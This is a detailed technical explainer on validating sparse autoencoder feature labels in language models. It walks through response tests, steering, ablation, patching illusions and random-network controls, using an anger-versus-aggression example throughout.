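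Quoted insults and contact sports are both hard to label for aggression. A witness who calmly repeats an insult in court is describing an aggressive act, so that passage contains aggression, but the dictionary entry doesn't. A rugby tackle within the rules isn't meant to injure anyone, but a punch in a boxing match is meant to hurt. The independent check suggested for the two-by-two test is therefore especially important for these texts.

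In the third round, the model looks for counterexamples to the label "anger". The graveside sentence is also about grief, so the feature might respond to grief or to any strong distress. The model could try sentences about a mourner who weeps quietly and thanks everyone for coming, a passenger terrified by turbulence, and a man who has long assumed, without much anger, that his neighbours wish him ill. If the activations are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, the feature responds only weakly to grief, fear and hostility when there is little or no anger, so the label "anger" passes all three tests.

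The search covers only the rival concepts that the model generates. *From Input to Output* describes a tool that could help find others. It puts tokens from the language model's whole vocabulary into short templates, such as "The" followed by the token, and measures the feature's response to each. For the anger feature, "furious" and "livid" would presumably rank near the top and "stabbed" much lower. The tool wouldn't reveal concepts that depend on a whole sentence, such as a polite threat.

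Even a correctly labelled "aggression" feature would probably have a few counterexamples. With 50 attempts, a model might find three harmless texts that activate it, perhaps about attacking a problem or crushing an opponent at chess. Comparing the labels' correct predictions, as in the two-by-two test, makes more sense than rejecting a label after a fixed number of failures.

The loop could miss a feature that mixes two concepts. The halfway feature from the two-concept calculation responds half as strongly to texts with one concept as to texts with both. A text expressing angry grief would therefore activate it at exactly half its maximum, and only activations above half count as false positives. The polite threat would also reach half, far above the one-twentieth threshold for a false negative. The loop would find no valid counterexample to "aggression", even though the feature responds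 as strongly to harmless anger as to calm aggression. The average activations in a two-by-two test would reveal the mixture.

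## What does changing the feature show about its meaning?

Changing a feature shows how it affects the model's output, which can differ from what activates it. Steering an anger feature would probably make the output more aggressive as well as angrier, so a test has to grade the two concepts separately to detect a wrong label. Even a clear effect can mislead, since the edit may change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

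### Responding to a concept without affecting it

A feature's encoder weights determine when it is active, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstructed activation. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, regardless of how later layers use the result. A feature can therefore respond reliably to aggression even if later layers do not use its direction, or use it for something else, such as identifying the speaker.

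Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured features' input and output roles separately in Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. The output score is high if strengthening the feature makes a token from the list a likely continuation of the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

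One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

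A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a feature responds to aggression, especially in an early layer. The failure matters more to someone who wants to use the feature for control. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues' SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.293 without any filter and 0.546 after they discarded features with output scores below 0.1. The benchmark's own SAE result was 0.191, so the filter explains only part of the improvement. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest activation statistics are often not the best ones to steer.

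### Editing one feature

Let $h$ be the model's activation, $z$ the list of feature activations, and $D$ the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. Steering raises one entry of $z$, and ablation sets it to zero or to its average, which gives a new list, $z'$. Adding only the intended change to $h$ preserves the SAE's reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues write this edit as

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

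In the invented SAE with three features, $h$ was (3, 1) and the SAE rebuilt it as (2.96, 1.28). The third feature was active at 1.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing it with this formula gives (2.04, −0.28), while decoding without the error gives (2, 0). Without the error, the second number in $h$ falls by 1 instead of 1.28, which understates the feature's contribution. Arad and colleagues decoded without adding the error back, so their steering results also include the effect of losing it.

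Keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error when editing a feature doesn't guarantee that the edited activation resembles one the model would produce naturally. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend further controls, including edits of the same size elsewhere, replacement values that occur on real texts, and measurements of behaviour that the edit shouldn't affect.

### Labels based on the output

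If the purpose is to control the model's output, it makes sense to label a feature by its effect on that output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tests two ways to do this. One multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the model's output weights, which gives the tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses. The other strengthens the feature on random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. An explainer then turns either list of tokens into a label.

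One way to test a label is to strengthen the feature while the model continues prompts such as "I think", do the same with two other features chosen at random, and have a judge model pick the set of texts that matches the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. When this was done for SAE features on the layer outputs of Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right for 49% of ordinary labels, which came from texts that activate the feature, and for 57% and 55% of the two kinds of output-based label. Ordinary labels were better at predicting which texts activate a feature. Labels based on both activating texts and outputs generally did best overall.

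Output-based labels can also help with features that have no known activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the labels and tokens to write new inputs for such features. These inputs activated 62% of the tested features on layer outputs, but only 9% of those on MLP outputs.

An ordinary label and an output-based label can both be right and still differ. One feature responded to text about business and competition, and strengthening it made the model write about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers compared the two labels for 100 features whose labels had passed both kinds of test. The labels were similar for 41 features and complementary for 23. The output-based label was more general for another 23, and the remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

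A feature could therefore respond to anger and promote words for aggression. "Anger" would be the right label for someone building a monitor, and "aggression" might be the right one for someone steering the model. The judge's test wouldn't do much to distinguish between these labels, because it compares the feature with two random ones. With either label, the judge could easily tell the feature's texts from texts about, say, birdwatching and tax law. The test would be more useful if one of the other features were known to promote words for anger.

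Paulo and colleagues measure the effect with intervention scoring, which works without a fixed set of choices. A scorer model reads a text and estimates the probability of the label. The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the label when the text comes from the edited model:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited text}) - \log p(\text{label} \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

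A strong enough edit can make almost any feature easy to describe, because the model then repeats the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same edit strength, which they measure by how far the edit shifts the next-token probabilities (the KL divergence).

Intervening on one feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words associated with reputation, although the texts that activated the feature had no simple description. More generally, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Labels for a trained SAE also scored differently from labels for a random SAE and from randomly assigned labels, which suggests that intervention scoring measures something real.

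But a wrong label can easily score higher than a random one. Suppose steering the anger feature raises the scorer's probability for "aggression" from 0.1% to 2%, and for "anger" from 0.1% to 3%. The scores are 3.0 and 3.4. Either would look good alone, so someone who had labelled the feature "aggression" would see the mistake only by scoring both labels on the same texts.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

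Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features without collecting any activations. They use the fact that a model stores a list of numbers for every input token (its embedding) and another for every output token (its unembedding). For feature $i$ and token $t$, the two scores are

$$\text{input}_{i,t} = e_i \cdot E_t, \qquad \text{output}_{i,t} = \mathrm{norm}(d_i) \cdot U_t,$$

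where $E_t$ is the embedding, $U_t$ is the unembedding, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step. A high input score means that the token tends to activate the feature. A high output score means that the feature makes the token more likely. Liu and Deng also multiply the decoder direction by the weights of the next attention layer, to find out whether the feature changes which earlier words the model draws on.

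They counted a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and in meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B qualified, though this share depends on cut-offs they chose partly by inspection. In Llama-3.1-8B, features in early layers matched input tokens and features in late layers matched output tokens, similar to what Arad and colleagues found in Gemma.

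Ablation supported the predictions. For each semantic feature, Liu and Deng chose as a control a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. Removing the semantic feature affected the predicted token more than removing its control in 88% to 100% of pairs. Features that the weights linked to attention also affected attention much more than their controls did. Some of these attention-linked features may have no meaning that a word like "aggression" could describe.

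For the anger feature, the list of promoted tokens would be a quick first check. Promoting "furious", "rage" and "livid" would make the label "aggression" look doubtful, while promoting "punch", "stab" and "threaten" would support it, at least as a description of the output. The semantic criterion is less suitable because it favours variants of one word, such as "http" and "HTTP". A good aggression feature might fail it simply because "punch", "stab" and "threaten" are spelled differently. Token lists also can't show whether the feature would respond to a polite threat made of ordinary words.

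### What activation data leave open

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that activation data generally can't determine the effect of editing a feature. Yet many researchers choose features by how closely their activations follow a behaviour, and then expect the behaviour to change when they edit those features.

Suppose anger and aggression always occur together in a dataset, so every activation has the form $(x, x)$, where the first number represents anger and the second aggression. Suppose also that the model's tendency to write a threat is $x$. The tendency could equal the first number, the second, or their average, and the data fit all three equally well. But setting the first number to zero would lower the tendency by $x$ in the first case, not at all in the second, and by $x/2$ in the third.

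The proof extends this to any edit that moves activations, on average, in a direction the data don't cover. Unless we assume more about how the output depends on the activation, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. More texts help only if they vary in that direction, as separating examples do.

Someone with access to the model can calculate the effect of a small edit directly. Write $F(h)$ for the output of interest and $\Delta(h)$ for the edit. The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ lists how much the output changes per unit change in each number of the activation, and one backward pass through the model computes it. The predicted average effect is

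$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big].$$

Guo and colleagues compare this with $\rho$, the effect that a linear probe implies when it has learned to predict the output from the feature's activity. The difference has three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The term $s$ arises when the output depends nonlinearly on the activation, so that the slope across texts differs from the slope at each text. The term $c$ arises because the activity that the probe measures varies with other things that the edit doesn't change. For example, an anger feature predicts threats partly because aggression features are active on the same texts, but ablating the anger feature doesn't remove the aggression features. The term $e$ arises when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity, as can happen with ablation.

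The researchers tested this on four language models with tasks such as capitals, antonyms and simple sums. When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of the cases where the removal had any effect. The probe did so in 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because the probe covers only the last token, so it predicts zero for any feature that is inactive there, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Probes that covered more tokens had this problem less but still overestimated the effects overall.

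In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on activation data had ranked one feature first for this task, but removing that feature barely changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely.

Gradients predict the effects of strong steering much less reliably. When the edit added five times the feature's maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half for 39% to 74% of features, depending on the model and how the researchers chose the features. Steering experiments often use edits about this large, so researchers still have to run the edited model.

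The experimenter also has to choose an output $F$ that separates the concepts. In the sentences about Mara and her landlord, $F$ could be the log-probability of "threw" minus that of "walked". For anger, it could be the log-probability of "furious" minus that of "calm" after "Mara walked him down the steps. She was". An anger feature should affect the second measure more than the first.

### Steering one concept often moves others

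In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured side effects for concepts they controlled. They generated about 383,000 sentences with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, such as news or science. They then varied how strongly two concepts correlated, for example positive sentiment and science, and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The language models stayed the same throughout.

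The features looked clean when the researchers examined only their activations. Most responded to a single concept, although each concept was spread over many features. Most methods, including supervised probes, recovered the concepts less well once the correlation exceeded .5.

For the steering test, the researchers chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on each concept and set it to five times its maximum activation, while preserving the reconstruction error. Probes on the last layer then measured all four concepts. The selectivity of a feature is the change in the log-probability of its own concept, divided by the summed changes for the others:

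$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\Delta \log p(\text{intended concept})|}{\sum |\Delta \log p(\text{other concepts})|}$$

For two standard SAE designs, the average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.32. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but that total covers every value of the other three concepts, so each one is smaller. The best features had selectivities near or above 1 in most cases, so clean control was possible for some concepts.

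These averages were almost the same whether the correlation in the SAE's training data was .1 or .9. The side effects may therefore come largely from the language model, whose later layers have their own associations between concepts. If so, steering with a feature that tracked only anger would still produce some aggression. This evidence is limited, however, because the sentences were simple and the measurements came from probes instead of generated text.

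Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Mueller and colleagues conclude that features can act on separate parts of the activation and still affect each other's concepts. So even if an "anger" direction and an "aggression" direction have a small cosine, steering along one may also affect the other's concept.

### The matching test

A steering test of the label "aggression" should therefore measure anger as well:

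1. Let the model continue several hundred neutral prompts, with and without steering the feature. The edit should be strong enough to have an effect but leave the text coherent. (The edit that pushed a "reasoning" candidate's exam score below chance was probably too strong.)
2. Have a grader answer two questions about each continuation, without knowing the label or whether steering was on. Is anyone angry? Does anyone act or speak to cause harm?
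3. Repeat this with a random feature at the same edit strength.
4. Count the continuations that contain only one of the two concepts.

The last step is necessary because the totals can be nearly equal. Suppose ordinary continuations have the same mix as the invented corpus, and steering a clean anger feature raises the share with anger from 2% to 60%. If angry passages contain aggression as often as in the corpus, the results are as follows:

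| Continuations | Both | Anger only | Aggression only | Total with anger | Total with aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |
| Anger feature steered | 54% | 6% | 0.1% | 60% | 54% |
| Aggression feature steered | 54% | 0.1% | 6% | 54% | 60% |

The anger feature raises the share of aggressive continuations from 2% to 54%. FADE's steering measure rates only the labelled concept, so this would count as a success. Selectivity is almost useless here too, because with these two concepts alone it is 0.97 for "aggression" and 1.03 for "anger". The difference is clearer in continuations that contain only one of the concepts. Among 500 continuations, about 30 would contain anger without aggression, and probably none or one would contain aggression without anger.

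The test would be more efficient if each prompt held one of the two concepts fixed. One prompt could be "The collector felt perfectly calm as he" and another "Alone in her car, she thought about the lost chapter and". Steering with an aggression feature should make the collector more violent without making him lose his temper. Steering with an anger feature should make the woman furious, even though there is nobody for her to hurt. The grader should judge only the new text, since the first prompt already mentions calm.

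Ablation can test the same thing by removing a feature. After a passage about a furious attack, removing an anger feature should make the continuation less angry but may leave the violence in place. Removing an aggression feature should make it less violent but may leave the anger. Because the feature is naturally active on such a passage, the edit doesn't require extreme values.

The result says most when combined with the two-by-two test of what the feature responds to:

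| Feature responds to | Steering mainly produces | What to make of the label "aggression" |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Aggression | It fits the response and the effect |
| Aggression | Neither concept | It fits the response, but the feature is a poor choice for steering |
| Anger | Aggression | It fits the effect, but would mislead someone building a monitor |
| Anger | Anger, often with aggression | It is wrong |

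### Edits that work through an unused route

A feature can pass the matching test and still play no part in how the unedited model handles aggression. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one text into the model's processing of another. If the output changes accordingly, that part seems to carry the relevant information.

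They showed that one direction can pass this test by combining two unrelated ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The value along the disconnected direction differs between the two texts, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The dormant direction could change the output, but its value is the same on both texts. Patching along $v$ transfers the difference from the disconnected direction to the dormant one, which then changes the output. The same thing happens in the three-number example near the start, where an edit along (1, 1, 0) succeeded without changing the number that mattered.

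The effect also occurs in a real model. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give something to someone, GPT-2 Small correctly predicts "Mary" as the recipient, using information about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry this information. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect of its own, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

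The comparison was a direction trained in the residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. The reduction was 140.7%, and 127.5% after the corresponding removal. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Other experiments also gave evidence that the model uses this direction.

Researchers disagree about what the MLP result means. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to be so common. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that other researchers reject the dormant-route interpretation and offers a more general explanation. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only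 if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

SAE features should be less prone to this illusion because they are trained to reconstruct activations, not to have a large effect on the output. Many SAEs also work on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. But searching 16,384 features for the one that most increases aggression also selects for large effects. Steering can succeed through a dormant route even more easily than patching can, because it adds the decoder direction whether or not the feature distinguishes the texts.

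Copying only values that occur naturally is a useful check. A researcher could take the feature's activation from "Relaxed about the rent, Mara threw the landlord down the steps" and insert it while the model processes the version in which she walks him down. The researcher could then compare the effect with that of copying the model's whole activation at the same position. If the single feature has a much larger effect than the whole activation, that effect is poor evidence of what the model normally does.

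### Used features that seem unimportant

The opposite error occurs when removing a feature changes little because the model can produce the same answer another way. If either of two features is enough to make the model write a frightened reply to a threat, the reply will stay frightened unless both are removed. This could easily happen with aggression if, like the emotions in the earlier study, it is spread over several features.

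Models can also compensate in less obvious ways. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled an attention layer, another attention layer had a larger effect, and some MLP layers had a smaller one. In the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score for the predicted token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concludes that ablation doesn't reliably measure a component's role, although the repair is usually incomplete, so very important components still stand out.

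Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is present before anyone removes anything. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

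Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope counteracts the signal, and stops when the signal is removed. For example, if a signal adds 5 points to an answer's score and a later component subtracts 2 in response, removing the signal lowers the score by only 3 points, even though no backup component has become active. The components tested were neurons and similar directions in the weights, so it is still unknown how often SAE features do the same.

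An "aggression" feature that passes the response tests should not lose its label just because one ablation has no effect. Removing it together with other features that respond to aggression would test whether they share a role, and trying several intervention strengths, as Ahmad and colleagues did, could reveal a component that counteracts the change. Removing twenty features may damage the text whatever they represent, so the group test also needs a control, such as removing twenty features that are equally active on the same passages but unrelated to aggression.

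## How can the checks themselves be checked?

Researchers can test a check on features whose meaning they already know, or on systems where a good score would have to be a mistake. The usual scores have done badly in both kinds of experiment. For example, SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get label scores close to those of SAEs trained on a real language model. But most of these experiments test whether a whole dictionary looks meaningful. No published study seems to have deliberately labelled anger features "aggression" and counted how often a check flags the label.

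### Two error rates

Every check passes some wrong labels and flags some right ones. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, 10% of the labels are wrong, and a check flags 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. It flags about 1,310 wrong labels and misses about 328. It also flags about 737 right labels, so 36% of its flags are false alarms.

The same check looks much better or worse depending on how many labels are wrong to begin with:

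| Share of labels that are wrong | Wrong labels that pass | Flags | False alarms among the flags | Wrong labels among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 942 | 86% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 328 | 2,048 | 36% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 983 | 4,506 | 13% | 8.3% |

Such a check would still be useful, because at 15 minutes per feature a person could review the 2,048 flagged features in 512 hours, compared with 4,096 hours for the whole dictionary. The 328 wrong labels that pass are the bigger worry, because nobody will look at them again.

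An average catch rate can also obscure which errors get through. Suppose one in five wrong labels names a neighbouring concept, and the rest are wrong in more obvious ways. A check that catches 95% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the neighbouring-concept errors has an average catch rate of 80%. Of the 328 wrong labels that pass, about 262 would then name a neighbouring concept. Someone deciding whether to trust the label "aggression" therefore needs the catch rate for neighbouring-concept errors.

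To measure a check's accuracy directly, a researcher could take features with reliable labels, swap some of them for the labels of neighbouring features, and count how many labels the check flags. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests are similar but change the labels at random. The sample would have to be fairly large. If a check flags 5 of 100 right labels, its true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which means 295 to 1,622 false alarms in this dictionary.

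It is hard to find features with reliable labels to test a check against, because there is no definitive list of what each feature means. Human judgement is an imperfect substitute, and the reference set for DECODE came from one person. It is easier to build a system that contains nothing for the check to find, and test the check on that.

### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of the same models with random weights, which can't have learned concepts such as aggression. As a stricter control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word produced a different input each time.

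A Llama model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, and an SAE can find that pattern. In an untrained model, one feature's strongest examples all contained the word "papers", and its label mentioned that word. A high score is correct in such a case, because the feature does respond to what its label describes. But the claim that the network uses the feature is empty, since an untrained network does nothing sensible with the information.

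These one-word features also provide a small set of known answers, because anyone can see which word activates them. The explainer still mislabelled some of them. One feature in a random network had three top examples that mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The active token was "Stark" each time, but the label described nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

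Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that did separate trained from random models. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The entropy $H$ is 0 for a feature that responds only to "papers" and 2 bits for one that responds equally to "punch", "stab", "shove" and "threaten". Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only trained models had features with both high entropy and high label scores.

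Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score is poor evidence that a dictionary contains concepts the model has learned. They don't conclude that SAEs fail on real models. Their result is also of little use for judging any single label. Entropy wouldn't help with the anger feature either, because a feature that responds to "livid", "furious" and "rage" has about the same entropy as one that responds to "punch", "stab" and "shove".

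### SAEs with random parts

Another control uses a real language model and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three such versions and compared them with ordinary SAEs:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but training can change them as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
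- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so chance largely determines what activates each feature. Training sets only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for one SAE design with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature for a concept, such as positive sentiment, predicts whether a text has it. Guessing gives 0.50. The editing score is high if, for example, swapping features makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

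| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Each label's score was a language model's accuracy on 50 activating passages and 50 random others. Labels for the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

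The comparison is less damaging than it first appears, because no single random version matched the trained SAE on everything. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE's probing accuracy with that of the frozen decoder, but its editing score with that of the soft-frozen decoder. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three training runs per version.

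The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so a soft-frozen feature can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with aggression. This is not far below the 0.71 of the feature halfway between anger and aggression.

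For labels, the encoder matters more than the decoder because it determines when a feature is active. Both decoder versions have ordinary, trained encoders, so their features can respond to real concepts and their labels can be right. The frozen encoder is the fairer control, and its labels did much worse, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7. The label score therefore did distinguish learned responses from random ones, but 30% is still a lot for features whose responses are mostly random, which suggests that a score of 0.7 is weak evidence that a label is right.

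Neither control reproduces the mistake on the anger feature, which is well trained and has a coherent meaning. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) comes somewhat closer, because it tests a specific claim about each feature. It selects features that are much more active on texts about a concept than elsewhere, then removes them to see whether the model's predictions get worse mainly on those texts. Its controls include random directions, scrambled features, and real features that are equally active but not strongly linked to the concept. The strongly linked features passed more often than the equally active controls, but some of them also failed. An anger feature would probably pass such a test for "aggression", because most of the texts where removing it worsens predictions contain both anger and aggression.

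### Artificial activations

One approach is to build data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active in each activation. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted a direction as found if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

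When all directions were equally common, an SAE that keeps the 20 largest feature activations for each input found 99.9% of them. Three other designs found almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts in real text are, the best design found 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

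As in the earlier experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, good reconstruction did not mean correct features. Artificial activations can't test a labelling method, though, because they don't come from text that an explainer could read or a scorer could use to judge whether a direction means "aggression". The directions were also active independently of each other, so the data contain no correlated concepts that a feature could track by mistake.

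### Dictionaries built with supervision

A third option is to take a real model and a task simple enough that people know which facts matter. The researchers who studied patching with sentences about Mary and John used the same task for this purpose. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary for GPT-2 Small from three facts about each sentence: who receives the object, who gives it, and whose name comes first. The vector for one value of a fact is the average activation on sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences:

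$$u_{\text{recipient}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{recipient}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Adding the overall average and the three vectors for a sentence gives an approximation of its activation. The researchers first confirmed that this dictionary works. They then compared SAEs with it on three tests:

1. Does the model still choose the right name when the rebuilt activation replaces the original, and does it lose this ability when only the reconstruction error remains?
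2. Can someone change one fact, such as the recipient, by editing a few features?
3. If a feature's activity matches a fact such as "the recipient is Mary", does editing the feature change the output in the way that this description predicts?

The third test is the most relevant to labels, since it checks whether a feature's effect matches a description of what the feature responds to. SAEs trained on ordinary web text and SAEs trained on sentences from the task both had features with clear meanings. Some newer SAE designs trained on the task sentences also allowed edits about as precise as those made with the supervised dictionary.

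Someone has to identify the right facts for every new task, which Makelov and colleagues consider the main drawback. With aggression, the answer key can also inherit the correlation it is supposed to expose. In the invented corpus, 90% of aggressive passages are also angry. If the model has perpendicular directions for anger and aggression, the average activation is (0.9, 1) on aggressive passages and (0.02, 0.02) overall. Subtracting the overall average gives a vector for aggression of (0.88, 0.98), which has a cosine of 0.74 with the aggression direction and 0.67 with the anger direction, so an anger feature would look like a fairly good match.

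Balanced texts avoid this problem. With equal numbers of texts in the four groups of the two-by-two test, the average is (0.5, 1) for aggressive texts and (0.5, 0.5) overall. The difference is (0, 0.5), which points exactly along the aggression axis.

### Annotated images with one change

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) present the best existing test of whether a feature tracks a concept or something correlated with it. They started with photographs of birds in which people had marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour or breast pattern. They matched each attribute with up to three SAE features whose combined activity best predicted it, measured by F1.

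A match of this kind can come from a correlation. If birds with striped bellies usually have striped backs, a feature for striped backs will match "striped belly" well. To test for this, the researchers used an image model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. For example, a plain breast becomes spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. An automatic classifier checked the edits, and people removed the failures.

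For each pair, they recorded whether the features matched to the added attribute switched on and whether those matched to the removed attribute switched off. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change for the added attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the average change for the removed one. Switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1. If ten edits replace a plain breast with a spotted one, and the "spotted" features switch on in seven cases while the "plain" features switch off in five, the score is 0.7 − (−0.5) = 1.2. The feature for striped backs would contribute nothing when only the belly changes.

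Klotz and colleagues also tried their measures on an untrained SAE and on random activations. The F1 match fell clearly in both cases, and the TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. Three older measures from other researchers did not reliably distinguish the conditions, and one of them gave the untrained SAE a better score than the trained ones.

The two new measures sometimes disagreed. For one SAE design, the match with the bird attributes improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On a second collection, in which the edits removed whole objects such as umbrellas from street scenes, the TAPAScore had almost no correlation with matches that used several features and a negative correlation with matches that used a single feature. Features can therefore fit the annotations better while responding less to the annotated attribute or object.

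This is much the same idea as the pair of sentences in which Mara throws or walks her landlord down the steps. A text version would need a large collection of text that people have annotated for both anger and aggression, and edits that change only one of them. Bad annotations would undermine both steps, since the TAPAScore depends on the matches. Klotz and colleagues also start from a concept and look for features that match it, while a label check starts from a feature. A feature labelled "aggression" might not be among those matched to aggression, which would itself be a reason to doubt the label.

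### Repeating the same check

A check can also fail in a simpler way, by giving a different answer each time. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured this for about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers changed one part of the pipeline at a time and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

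The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the same feature's score across versions of the pipeline. A value of 1 means the change made no difference, and a value near 0 means the scores are almost all noise. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
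|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
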